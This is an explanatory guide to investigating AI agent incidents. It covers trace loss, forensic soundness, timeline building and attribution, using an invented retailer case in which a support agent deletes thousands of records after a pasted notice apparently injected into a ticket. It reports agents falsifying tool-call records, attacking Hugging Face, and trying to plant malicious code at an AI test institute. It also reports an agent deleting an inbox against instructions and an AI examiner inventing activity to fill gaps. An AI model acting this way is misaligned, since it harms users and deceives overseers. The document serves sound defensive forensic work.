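├── execute_tool open_ticket      14:02:42    1 s
├── chat support-model            14:02:43    6 s   3,480
├── execute_tool search_accounts  14:02:49    2 s
├── chat support-model            14:02:51   13 s   6,850
├── execute_tool delete_accounts  14:03:04   19 s
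└── chat support-model            14:03:23    8 s   7,010
```

The top span covers the whole session. Each "chat" span below it records one call to the model, and each "execute_tool" span records one tool call. An investigator can quickly see that the agent opened a ticket, searched the accounts and then called the delete tool.

The second model call had 580 more input tokens than the first, and most of them must have come from the ticket. If the complaint alone is about 120 tokens, and the complaint with the pasted notice is about 550, the second call's input very probably included the notice.

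The trace contains neither the ticket nor the delete command, so the investigator can't tell whether the agent followed the notice or misread the complaint.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry attaches details to a span as named values called attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the main ones for calls to a model and for tool calls:

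| Detail | Attribute | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | Required if available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Tokens in and out | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended |
| Tool and call identifier | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended |
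| Standing instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Only if someone opts in |
| Prompts and replies | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Only if someone opts in |
| Tool arguments and results | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only if someone opts in |

All of these attributes have the status "Development", so their names and structure may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which covers the top span in the example, has the same status. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) found no official release there as of 21 August.

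Monitoring software that follows OpenTelemetry's current conventions does not record prompts, replies or tool arguments unless someone turns this on. OpenTelemetry's reasons are the sensitivity of the text, its size and the cost of storing it. Version 1.27 of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed software to capture prompts and replies as long as users could switch this off. An investigator therefore has to check which version the software followed before drawing conclusions from a missing prompt.

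A company that wants to record the text can put it on the spans, or store it separately and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic. The investigator then has a second store to preserve, possibly with its own deletion schedule. Separate storage can also preserve text from traces that the software discards, because the conventions advise uploading the text even for those traces.

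### Sampling

OpenTelemetry keeps every trace by default, but companies with heavy traffic often turn on sampling, which keeps only some of them. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling* suggests that most applications start by keeping a fixed percentage, and uses 10% as its example. The software decides whether to keep a trace at the start of the request, using the trace's random identifier. In the retailer's case that is 14:02:38, before the agent has opened the ticket, so the software is no more likely to keep a harmful session than a harmless one. At a 10% rate, there is a 90% chance that the investigator would find no trace of the session.

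The odds are worse when one incident produces several traces. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Greptime points out that the tool's server starts a separate trace unless the agent passes its own trace identifier along. Suppose that the agent, the tool server and the service in front of the database each start their own trace, and that each keeps 10% independently. The probability that all three survive is:

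0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If three services each keep 10% of their traces independently, all three traces of an incident survive only one time in a thousand. At least one survives in about 27% of incidents (1 − 0.9³), so an investigator who has any trace will almost always have only part of the record. If the services share one identifier and follow the first service's sampling decision, they keep or lose the whole record together, and the probability of a complete record rises to 10%.

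A company can also wait until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it, which is called tail sampling. OpenTelemetry gives the example of keeping only traces with errors or long delays. The support agent's deletion succeeded, and 53 seconds is an ordinary length for an agent session, so a rule like that could discard the trace. A rule to keep every trace with a `delete_accounts` span would have saved it, but someone has to think of that rule before the incident.

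The retailer probably doesn't need to sample its traces at all. OpenTelemetry suggests that companies may not want to sample if they produce tens of small traces per second or fewer, or if regulations forbid them to drop data. Even 5,000 support sessions a day would average only one every 17 seconds.

### Losses on the way to the platform

Spans that survive sampling still have to reach the monitoring platform. The software holds finished spans in a memory queue and sends them in batches. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* gives the default settings:

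| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Size of the queue | 2,048 spans |
| Largest batch | 512 spans |
| Delay between exports | 5 seconds |
| Time limit for one export | 30 seconds |

When the queue is full, the software drops spans. The support agent's trace has eight spans, so the queue could hold 256 traces of that size. If the platform stopped responding, a busier service producing 100 spans a second would fill the queue in about 20 seconds. Under OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for this software, the software also drops a batch if its export fails, although the component that sends the batch may retry first.

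Crashes cause a more misleading loss, because the software exports only finished spans. Suppose responders kill the harness at 14:03:10, while the database is still processing the deletion. The span for the delete call never finishes, so it is never exported. The top span is lost too, since it ends only when the session does. From the surviving spans, the agent would appear to have opened a ticket, searched the accounts and stopped.

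The conventions recommend recording why the model stopped generating, so the trace might still show that the last model call stopped to request a tool. If no tool span follows, that suggests something is missing. Here too, suspending the harness is safer than killing it, because unfinished spans stay in memory, where a checkpoint can capture them.

Many companies also route spans through OpenTelemetry's Collector, a separate program that forwards them to the platform. OpenTelemetry lists ways the Collector can lose data, including a full queue, a crash while data is waiting in memory, a failed or full disk, and misconfiguration. According to the monitoring company Splunk, the Collector by default retries for up to five minutes and then drops the data. A ten-minute outage at the platform could therefore erase the record of the whole session.

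The Collector's own log can reveal such losses. Elastic, another monitoring company, lists "sending queue is full" among the messages that indicate lost data. Investigators should copy this log early, because without it they can't distinguish an outage from a period when the agent did nothing.

### Content that changes

A span can also reach the platform with some of its content missing. By default, OpenTelemetry allows 128 attributes per span and does not limit their length, but companies can set a length limit and platforms may impose their own. The conventions require messages to appear in the order in which the model received them, so a limit that keeps only the beginning of the text removes the newest messages first. In the model call before the deletion, the newest messages are the ticket and the search results, which the investigator most wants to read.

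Redaction can also make a trace less useful as evidence. Some platforms mask passwords and personal data only on the screen, so the original may still be in storage. If the company's software removes the data before export, nobody can recover it from the trace. A redaction rule that replaces every customer number with the same placeholder would also stop the investigator from matching the agent's search results to the deleted accounts.

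Changes to OpenTelemetry's conventions can make existing evidence seem missing. Version 1.37 changed how software records prompts and replaced `gen_ai.system`, which identified the provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists other renamed or removed attributes, including the old token-count attributes. Software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep using the old names until someone opts in to the new ones, so two services in one company may use different names for the same thing.

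If the retailer had switched to the new names on Monday, a search for `gen_ai.provider.name` would find no model calls before that day. An investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent had just gone into service. It is safer to search for both names and to note the version of the monitoring software, which spans normally include.

### Testing traces against McKemmish's criteria

The usual test of forensic soundness comes from McKemmish (2008), in *When Is Digital Evidence Forensically Sound?*, which proposes four criteria:

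1. The forensic process has not affected the meaning of the evidence.
2. Examiners have identified all errors and explained them well enough to remove doubt about the evidence.
3. Someone independent can examine and verify the whole process.
4. The person who did the analysis has enough relevant experience.

These criteria apply to collecting and analysing evidence, not to the record itself. An investigator could export the retailer's trace flawlessly and still have a trace that records no deletion. However, monitoring software does much of what a forensic tool does, since it selects, copies and converts the evidence before any investigator arrives. It makes sense to test the software against them too, especially as McKemmish counts completeness and reliability as the two most critical properties of digital evidence.

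Whether a trace preserves the meaning of the original data depends on the settings. McKemmish accepts a change of presentation, such as a different date format, if the underlying data stays the same. A platform that converts traces can meet that standard. For example, Arize, a monitoring company, adds its own attributes to incoming spans but keeps the originals, and an investigator should export both. Truncation and redaction are harder to defend because they can remove the words that give a message its meaning.

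Even an intact span may record less than it appears to. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, lists things that traces and spans do not fully capture, including retrieved passages, items in memory and changes to outside systems. For example, a `delete_accounts` span with no error shows that the tool returned normally but not what happened in the database.

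Traces do worst on McKemmish's criterion that the nature and effect of each error be explained. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results*, from a US working group on digital evidence, names incompleteness and inaccuracy as the main types of error in forensic tools. Sampling and full queues both make traces incomplete. A warning that "some spans may be missing" would not be enough to meet McKemmish's criterion. The investigator has to find out the sampling rate, when the queues overflowed and whether the platform was down.

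Comparing the provider's token bill with the stored traces can reveal a large loss. If the provider billed the retailer for 40 million input tokens that Tuesday and the traces add up to 4 million, roughly nine-tenths of the activity is missing, most likely because of 10% sampling. This check won't detect the loss of a single session, since the four model calls in the example used only about 20,000 input tokens. It also doesn't cover tool calls, which the provider doesn't bill in the same way.

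Transparency is easier to achieve. OpenTelemetry publishes its specifications, so an outside expert can check when the software is supposed to drop a span. The investigator can record the exact query, account and time range, and keep the raw export with the results. Proving which settings applied at the time is harder. Some samplers let a company change the sampling rate remotely while the agent is running, so the configuration an investigator finds later may not be the one in use when the traces were recorded.

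The requirement for experience can be hard to meet because the work requires knowledge of both monitoring systems and forensic procedure. An engineer who reads traces every day may never have kept a chain of custody. A forensic examiner who has never run a monitoring system may mistake an empty prompt field for evidence of deletion when the software never recorded prompts.

An investigator can therefore handle a trace soundly, but the monitoring software that recorded it will usually fall short of the standard for errors unless the company has kept the software's settings and its logs of lost data.

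### What the platforms protect against

A trace also has to stay intact on the platform until someone needs it. For *NovaFabric*, Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tools on 4 June 2026, including LangSmith, Langfuse, Datadog and MLflow. None offered a cryptographic way to detect changes to stored traces, such as a hash chain, so Ardebili warns that an administrator could alter or delete a trace without detection. The tools also could not prove that redaction had removed a secret from a trace.

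Amazon, Microsoft and Google had the same gaps in their cloud services. Amazon's CloudTrail had the closest thing to protection, a feature that signs summaries of its log files so that customers can detect changes. But these logs cover calls to Amazon's services, and the signatures don't protect the prompts and replies in an agent session.

Ardebili built NovaFabric to fill this gap, so he has a reason to emphasise it. He also relied on documentation, which may omit some of a platform's features. The finding is still plausible, because developers bought these products for debugging and didn't expect colleagues to forge traces. Complete recording is hard even for NovaFabric, which in ten test scenarios captured every expected model call and Model Context Protocol call, but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the scenarios required.

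LangGraph, a framework for building agents, lets developers return to a saved point in a session and rerun the later steps with a live model. If an engineer does this to find out what went wrong in an incident, the new steps may differ from the original ones. Unless someone labels the new records as a rerun, an investigator could mistake them for part of the incident.

Before relying on any platform, the investigator should find out how long it keeps traces, who can edit or delete them, and whether it logs those changes and each person's access. The investigator should also check whether an export includes the original attributes and a count of those the software dropped. Arize keeps the originals, but this is useful only if the export includes them. Many of these answers depend on the customer's contract and settings, so the investigator needs the ones that applied to the retailer's account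 on the day of the incident.

### Do routine records have to be perfect?

A company could fairly object that this standard is too high. Banks, hospitals and delivery firms keep routine records that contain errors and have no cryptographic protection, and people often rely on them in disputes. Software produced the retailer's trace automatically, before anyone knew there would be a dispute, so nobody wrote it to support one side. McKemmish leaves admissibility to the court, and an imperfect record may be admissible under the rules on business records.

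A trace is better evidence that something happened than that it didn't. If a trace has a span for `delete_accounts` at 14:03:04, by far the most likely explanation is that the harness ran that tool then. Sampling and full queues remove spans, but they don't invent them. A missing span is much weaker evidence that a tool didn't run, because the software may have lost the span.

McKemmish also describes a stricter approach from a 2003 doctoral thesis by Spenceley. It would require a party offering computer output as evidence to show that a second mechanism was in place and would probably have caught any errors. Meeting this standard for every business record would be demanding, but it is sensible for an investigator's main findings. In the retailer's case, the database's audit log could be the second mechanism.

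The table below applies only if nobody has seriously claimed that the trace was forged. If someone has, every finding needs support from a record that the suspected forger couldn't change.

| Finding | Is the trace enough? | Best support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was running at 14:02 | Yes | Provider's usage records |
| The agent searched before it called the delete tool | Yes, if both spans survive | Transcript |
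| A particular version of the model answered | Usually, if the trace names the responding model | Provider's records |
| The pasted notice was in the context | Only if the trace contains the full messages | Ticket system and provider's copy of the request |
| The agent deleted 4,100 records | No | Database audit log |
| The agent made no other delete calls | No | A complete, independent log of all deletions |
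| Nobody has altered the trace | No | An earlier copy held by someone else |

Even a trace with no text can be strong evidence when combined with another record. Suppose the database log shows that the service account deleted 4,100 rows between 14:03:05 and 14:03:22. The trace shows the agent's delete call running from 14:03:04 to 14:03:23, and the nightly clean-up script, which shares the account, wasn't due for hours. If the two clocks agree, the investigator can attribute the deletion to the agent with some confidence.

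## How is one timeline built from agent transcripts and system logs?

Investigators can match a deletion to a tool call by time only if the clocks that timestamped the two records were in sync, and clocks on different machines are seldom exactly in sync. Long agent sessions also leave thousands of entries in several formats. Investigators handle both problems with a super-timeline, a single chronological list of events from every source.

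### Where super-timelines come from

Early timeline tools, such as the Coroner's Toolkit, which Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released in 1999, read only the times that a file system keeps for each file. Over the next decade, others wrote scripts to extract times from log files, but most scripts handled only one format, and investigators had to find each file themselves. Guðjónsson replaced the scripts with one program, log2timeline, which could search a whole disk. By 2010 it had 26 input modules, each for a different kind of record.

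Guðjónsson's paper gives little evidence that super-timelines save time. It cites one test by Olsson and Boldt, in which people solved an invented case in 14 minutes with a similar tool and in 45 minutes with a well-known forensic program. The case suited a timeline because it depended on what someone did during a particular period.

Plaso, the successor to log2timeline, follows the same four steps:

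1. Parse each source. The program works out a file's format and uses the matching parser to extract its entries. According to Plaso's *Using log2timeline.py*, it goes through the entire disk image or folder and writes what it finds to one storage file.
2. Convert each entry to a common format. Plaso's *Scribbles about events* lists the parts of an event: a time, what the time represents (such as a file's creation), the source, details such as the command, and context such as the machine or user account. Plaso converts all times to UTC.
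3. Merge the events. A second program, psort, sorts them and combines duplicates.
4. Filter the result. An investigator can ask for everything within five minutes of a given moment, or for every event that matches a search along with the five events on either side of it.

Some of Plaso's design choices cause problems when building a timeline of agent activity. It can't store an event with a duration, so a tool call that ran for 19 seconds needs one event for its start and another for its end. An event with no known time gets a timestamp of zero, the start of 1970, so a filter for the day of the incident could leave it out. Plaso also merges duplicate events, which could hide a retry if the agent sent the same command twice in one second and the log recorded only whole seconds. It reports how many duplicates it has removed (23,157 in one example from its documentation) and has an option to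 keep them all.

### Turning an agent session into events

AgentDFIR can export an agent's timeline in a format that Plaso also uses, so an investigator can read it alongside the computer's own events. Whichever tool the investigator uses, the work goes like this:

1. Choose the sources. The timeline needs a record from each system that took part, including at least one that the agent couldn't change. Guðjónsson recommends firewall and proxy logs for this purpose.
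2. Define the fields. Each event needs its time as logged, its corrected time, the action, the outcome, and the file and line it came from. Transcripts may supply most of this. *Lab Notes* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, found the time, tool name, exact command, full output and working directory in the records of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
3. Normalise the clocks. The investigator converts all times to UTC and corrects each machine's error, but keeps the original time beside the corrected one.
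4. Join records on their identifiers. In OpenClaw, a session is a long-lived conversation and a run is the handling of one request within it, as Gruber and Hilgert explain. The session identifier may cover weeks of activity. The run identifier narrows this to one request, and the tool-call identifier to one action.
5. Link each subagent to its parent. Some transcripts help with this. The records that *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts* lists for Claude Code include "sidechain" flags, which mark a subagent's entries. AgentDFIR reports any agent that appears without a verified parent as a finding, because it may mean that a transcript is missing.
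6. Mark every compaction. The investigator can then see which later decisions rested on a summary of the earlier text.
7. Attach a confidence label to each event.

Plaso extracts events in a form as close as possible to the original records and leaves broader interpretation to later analysis. This is a good rule for agent timelines too. For example, "The agent deleted 50 records" is a conclusion drawn from several entries, and it should be kept separate from those entries so that someone else can check it.

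### The support agent's timeline

Suppose that, after losing 4,100 records on 6 October 2026, the retailer puts its agent back into service with a limit of 50 records per delete command. On 20 October the agent deletes 50 more, and only three of them are duplicates. In this invented timeline, all times are in UTC and the labels are AgentDFIR's:

| Corrected time | Time as logged | Source | Event | Identifiers | Label |
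|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30.000 | Same | Ticket system | Customer asks for duplicate accounts to go | Ticket 8812 | Requested |
| 10:12:41.000 | 10:12:43.400 | Main transcript | Agent opens the ticket | Run r-51, call tc-198 | Observed |
| 10:13:20.000 | 10:13:22.400 | Main transcript | Compaction: a summary replaces the ticket text | Run r-51 | Observed |
| 10:13:41.000 | 10:13:43.400 | Main transcript | Agent starts a subagent to remove duplicates | Call tc-201, subagent s-2 | Observed |
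| 10:13:49.900 | 10:13:52.300 | Subagent transcript | Subagent sends a search | Call tc-203 | Corroborated |
| 10:13:50.100 | Same | Database log | Database runs the search | Same command text | Corroborated |
| 10:14:05.580 | Same | Provider's log | Model generates the delete call | Call tc-204 | Observed |
| 10:14:05.500 | 10:14:07.900 | Subagent transcript | Harness sends the delete command | Call tc-204 | Corroborated |
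| 10:14:06.100 | Same | Database log | Database deletes 50 records | Same command text | Corroborated |
| 10:14:12.600 | 10:14:15.000 | Main transcript | Agent tells the customer that the duplicates are gone | Run r-51 | Reported |

The subagent that deleted the records never read the ticket. It had only the instructions that the main agent wrote after compaction had replaced the ticket with a summary. The customer's meaning could have changed in the summary or in the instructions, so the investigator should compare the ticket, the summary and the instructions.

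The "reported" label on the closing message applies to its claim that the duplicates are gone, not to the fact that the agent sent the message.

### Correcting the clocks

The harness logged the delete call at 10:14:07.900, and the database logged the deletion at 10:14:06.100. If both times were right, the records disappeared 1.8 seconds before the agent's command, so that command couldn't have deleted them. The investigator would then have to find out who else was using the service account.

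The investigator compared both machines with a time server during collection. The harness clock was 2.4 seconds fast, give or take 0.2 seconds, and the database clock was correct to within 0.1 seconds. The corrected time of the call is:

10:14:07.900 − 2.4 s = 10:14:05.500

The call came 0.6 seconds before the deletion. Before relying on that order, the investigator has to consider how far off each time could still be. Clocks establish which of two events came first only when the gap between them exceeds their combined uncertainty:

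|t₁ − t₂| > u₁ + u₂

Here t₁ and t₂ are the corrected times, and u₁ and u₂ are the largest errors that could remain in them. The gap of 0.6 seconds is larger than the combined uncertainty of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 seconds, so the order is established. If the investigator had known the harness's error only to within a second, a gap of 0.6 seconds would not have been enough to establish the order.

A clock offset is valid only for the time it was measured. On 6 October the same harness's clock was 1.4 seconds fast. An investigator who reused that figure would place the delete call at 10:14:06.500, which is 0.4 seconds after the deletion. That gap is larger than the test's 0.3-second threshold, so the wrong order would pass.

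Investigators can use the search to check the offset at the time of the incident. By its own clock, the harness sent the search at 10:13:52.300 and received the result at 10:13:52.700. The database logged the search at 10:13:50.100 by its clock, which must have been between those two moments. The harness clock was therefore between 2.2 and 2.6 seconds ahead of the database clock, which agrees with the later measurement. If the two estimates had disagreed, a person or program might have reset a clock in between, and one offset wouldn't fit the whole session.

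Timestamps have other sources of error. Some logs record when a command started and others when it finished, which can reverse the apparent order of a slow command and a fast one. If a log drops fractions of a second, its times can be off by up to a second. Since 2021 Plaso has preserved the precision of the original record, so an investigator can distinguish a time of exactly 10:14:06 from one that could be anywhere in that second.

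### When the clocks can't decide

The provider's log shows the model generating the delete call at 10:14:05.580, 0.08 seconds after the harness apparently sent the command. If the provider's clock is also accurate to within 0.1 seconds, the combined uncertainty is 0.3 seconds, so the timestamps can't show which event came first.

The identifier tc-204, which appears in both records, can establish their order. In this system, the provider creates the identifier when the model generates the call, and the harness couldn't have used it before then. The provider's entry therefore comes first in the table even though its time is later. Without knowing which system creates the identifier, an investigator could conclude only that the two records concern the same call.

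The database log doesn't contain tc-204, so the investigator had to match the deletion by its command text and rely on the clocks to order the events. A harness can avoid this by adding the identifier to each database command as a comment, if the database logs the full text of commands.

### Agents working in parallel

Suppose the main agent had started another subagent at the same time, which changed a customer's email address at 10:14:06.050 by the corrected harness clock. The deletion's timestamp is only 0.05 seconds later, so we can't tell from the clocks which change came first. No identifier links the two changes either.

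Computer scientists describe this situation with the happened-before relation, which Leslie Lamport defined in 1978. Event A happened before event B if at least one of these is true:

- A and B took place in the same process, and A came first.
- A was the sending of a message, and B was its receipt.
- A happened before some other event, which happened before B.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In the retailer's case, starting the subagent happened before its search, which happened before its delete call. The email change and the delete call are concurrent because neither subagent sent the other anything. A plain list has to put one of them first, so the investigator should mark the pair as unordered or give each agent its own column.

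The same problem can arise within one agent. If a model's reply contains several tool calls, the harness may run them at the same time, and the transcript may not list them in the order they ran.

This approach was useful in the July 2026 investigation, where Wijk and colleagues traced board messages among about 1,200 agents. An agent can read a message only after another agent posts it, so investigators can order those two events even when the timestamps are poor. But this works only for channels the investigators know about. Two agents can also influence each other through a shared file or a database row, so events that look concurrent may not be.

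### Sequence and cause

An earlier event could have influenced a later one, but it may not have. In July 2026, some agents were using a different message board about five hours before another agent set up the main one. The transcript of the agent that set up the main board shows that it didn't know about the earlier board, so it hadn't copied the idea from there.

The founder made the opposite error. It concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when the others had found its messages and then begun posting their own.

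Timing can still suggest a cause worth testing. On the evening of 9 July, one agent warned the others to stop an experiment after the agents trying it on themselves fell silent. Wijk and colleagues found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. In the surrounding 16 hours, no more than four stopped in any other five-minute period. That makes coincidence less likely, but the team didn't have time to confirm that the experiment had stopped the seven agents.

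Content is often better evidence than timing. If the retailer's delete command lists 50 account numbers that appear in the search results and nowhere else in the subagent's context, the numbers almost certainly came from the search. The investigator still wouldn't know why the subagent treated all 50 as duplicates.

### Estimating times that nobody recorded

The transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. The team estimated them like this:

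1. They looked for tool calls whose results revealed the real time, such as a command that prints the date or a fresh reply from a web server. They checked that each time came from the relevant call and fitted the order of the transcript.
2. For an action between two known times, they assumed that every message in the transcript took equally long.
3. For an action before the first known time or after the last one, they extended the trend if at least four known times nearby fitted a straight line. Otherwise, they used the transcript's approximate start or end.

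They also adjusted the method for container resets and sometimes used the creation time of an agent's first post on the board as an extra known time.

Suppose message 40 has a known time of 09:00:00 and message 60 has a known time of 09:10:00. The method spaces the messages evenly, 30 seconds apart, which places message 45 at 09:02:30. But if a command at message 40 took eight minutes and the remaining messages followed quickly, message 45 came at about 09:08:25, so the estimate is almost six minutes early.

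To measure the error, the team hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the known time. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so most of the tests had other known times close by on both sides. The team therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, ten with times found in the transcripts and ten with estimated times. The transcript times were accurate to within a few seconds, and the estimates to within a few minutes.

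Checking against outside data was a better test, but ten estimates is a small sample. If a quarter of all the estimates had been wrong by hours, a random sample of ten would have included none of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). The ten also came from between known times, so they are weak evidence about estimates at the beginnings and ends of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues warn that estimates there, and in long stretches without a known time, may be wrong by hours.

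The estimated times are good enough for counting messages per hour, as the team did in its charts, but they are much weaker evidence of which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool-call record before the agent whose method the others adopted, but the team notes that inaccurate times could explain this. Another falsification appeared to predate the message board, which the team thought was probably an error in the order, the time or the classification.

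### Grouping events without hiding failures

Investigators group events because tens of thousands are too many to read one at a time. Hugging Face, for example, sorted its recovered actions into clusters. Grouping can easily hide failed attempts. In an account excerpted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reported that most of the agents' actions "went nowhere" and that the noise from thousands of failures hid the successful path. A timeline of successes alone would be easier to follow but would make the attack look more direct than it was. It would also leave out systems that the agents tried and failed to enter, whose owners may need to check them.

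A tool can reduce clutter in the timeline without discarding events. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a design for investigating cloud break-ins automatically, sorts events into four classes: enumeration, retrieval, denied and destructive. Refused requests therefore stay visible. An event that doesn't clearly fit a class keeps its original name, because a wrong label is worse than no label. *Agent ATO* (2026) displays a coding agent's actions as a row of marks in the order they ran. Its filters highlight one type of action, such as reading or writing files, without hiding the others, and the user can open any mark to see the complete messages.

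*Agent ATO*'s types describe what a command does, but an investigator also needs to know whether it worked. A grouped entry should therefore include the number of attempts and their outcomes, with links to the original records. It should count timeouts separately from failures, since a command that timed out may still have worked.

Gaps need entries of their own, or readers will assume that nothing happened. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* stores them as explicit fields in the timeline, and AgentDFIR reports any part of a transcript that it can't read as a gap. Plaso labels events from damaged records as "corrupted" and those from deleted or leftover data as "recovered". Later on 20 October, the retailer's timeline might include these two entries:

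| Period | Entry | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 11:02:10 to 11:09:45 | 212 requests for order histories, run r-57 | 3 succeeded, 204 were refused, 5 timed out with unknown results |
| 11:09:45 to 11:21:00 | Gap in the transcript after a container reset | Database log is complete and contains two deletions by the service account |

The gap entry names the records that do cover the period, so a reader can see that the deletions took place but that the transcript doesn't link them to the agent. It would be wrong to fill the gap with whatever the agent was doing before and after. *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system made this mistake while reconstructing a phone user's activity from partial memory images. It invented activity for the missing periods, so its timeline looked complete, while a human examiner marked the gaps.

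A record from inside a gap in an agent's transcript doesn't necessarily show that the agent was running at the time. Wijk and colleagues traced one message on the board to an agent whose transcript had ended about three and a half hours earlier. A background program that the agent had started was still running and had posted the message automatically. The team thought the agent was probably still running too and that the end of its transcript was missing, but they couldn't establish that from the message alone.

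## Why do methods built for intrusions misfire on agents?

On the retailer's timeline, the delete call comes just before the records disappear. An investigator used to break-ins might see nothing wrong with the call, because the right account sent a permitted command from the usual machine. Intrusion investigations look for four main signs of an attacker, and an agent that misuses its own access may show none of them.

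| Sign | What investigators look for | Why it can be absent at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | A stolen password, an exploited flaw, a login from an unfamiliar address | The service account had permission to delete records, and the harness logged in from its usual machine |
| Malicious code | Malware or hacking tools | The harness was the retailer's own software, and the suspicious notice was plain English in a ticket |
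| Movement between accounts | An intruder using one account or machine to reach another | The agent already had access to both the tickets and the customer records |
| Departure from a baseline | Activity at odd hours, in odd amounts or of an odd kind | The agent works at all hours, and deleting accounts is part of its job |

The loss of 4,100 records on 6 October might have set off an alarm for unusual volume, if the retailer had one. The 50 deletions on 20 October probably wouldn't have, because they were within the new limit.

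The same methods also raise false alarms. During an ordinary task, an agent may work through the night, send hundreds of requests in seconds and retry commands after a refusal. On an employee's account, that would suggest a stolen password.

Intrusion methods still work when an agent goes beyond the access it has. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stole credentials and took over machines, which left the kind of traces investigators know. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) describes a case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where an agent under test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

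### Five explanations for one action

AI Investigations, a website that collects case files on AI incidents, points out that investigators rarely know at the start whether an agent acted by itself, served someone as a tool or was the target of an attack. When a harmful action took place under a valid credential, they have at least five explanations to test:

| Explanation | Records that should exist if it is true | Records that would count against it |
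|---|---|---|
| The user asked for it | A request for this action from someone entitled to make it, with a copy in the ticket or chat system | A complete transcript with no such request, or an instruction that forbids the action |
| The agent misread the request | A real request with more than one possible meaning, and a command that fits the wrong one | A command with a condition that appears nowhere in the request |
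| The agent acted on its own initiative | A tool call that no request, memory file or scheduled job accounts for | An earlier instruction to do it, from any source |
| Injected text steered it | The text in the agent's context before the action, and details in the command that match it | Proof that the text arrived later, or the same action in sessions that never contained it |
| An outsider used the credential | A database entry with no matching tool call, or a connection from an unfamiliar machine | A matching tool call in both the transcript and the provider's copy |

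Initiative is the hardest of these to establish because an investigator has to rule out every other source for the action, which requires the whole context, including memory files and scheduled jobs. Gruber and Hilgert suggest tracing each important action back to a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning. A memory entry may itself have an earlier source, since the agent could have written it weeks earlier after reading injected text.

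They also propose grading each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. This scale has no grade for actions caused by injected text or a stolen credential, so an investigator should check for both before using it.

An outsider can also leave a matching tool call. Someone who takes over an employee's chat account can tell the agent to delete the records, and the transcript will show an ordinary request. In that case, the evidence of an intruder is in the chat account's login records.

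Two explanations can be true at once. The retailer's customer did ask for some accounts to be removed, and the pasted notice may have widened that request to thousands more. If so, the report should describe what the request and the notice each contributed.

Investigators can sometimes test a suspected misreading directly. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted much of a Meta executive's inbox even though she had told it not to act. According to AI Investigations, the most-cited cause is that compaction removed her instruction, but this is her own reconstruction and nobody else has examined it. Someone with the transcript could check whether the summary in the compaction entry still contained the instruction.

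### Why the logs don't name the agent

A database identifies each user by the credential they connect with, and agents often use someone else's. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs under the developer's login, so the operating system attributes its commands to the developer. The support agent shares a service account with a nightly script. An email assistant may use an access token, a digital pass its user granted by signing in. Goli lists shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens as obstacles to attribution.

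The First 72 Hours' *Forensic Debt*, an essay by a former incident responder, describes how one agent may use many keys, tokens and roles across several companies' systems, so investigators have no single account to follow from one system to the next.

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, has offered a partial remedy since 2020. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. With impersonation, the agent's token identifies only the user, so the receiving system cannot tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can identify both.

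To get a delegated token, the harness sends an authorization server one token that represents the user and another that represents the agent. The server checks both tokens and decides whether to issue a new one that names both the user and the agent. If the harness sends only the user's token, the result can only be impersonation.

Suppose the retailer had used delegation on 6 October, and an employee called D. Hale had assigned the ticket to the agent. The contents of the token might look like this:

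```
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://customers.retailer.example",
  "exp": 1791295620,
  "scope": "customers.read customers.delete",
  "sub": "d.hale@retailer.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "support-agent"
  }
}
```

The first two lines name the server that issued the token and the system that should accept it. The third line gives the token's expiry time, 14:07 UTC, in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer `sub` is the person whose rights the agent is using. The `act` entry, called the actor claim, names the agent.

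If the token is genuine, it shows that the server allowed the agent to delete records on Hale's behalf, but not that Hale asked for this deletion or knew about it. It also can't show what the agent had read or which session was responsible, since hundreds of sessions could use the name `support-agent`.

The token doesn't prove that the agent made the request. If it is a bearer token, as many access tokens are, it works for anyone who presents it, so a thief who copied it would leave the same two names in the log. If the database records only the outer `sub`, only Hale's name will appear in its log, which is worse than a service account's name because it points to an innocent employee.

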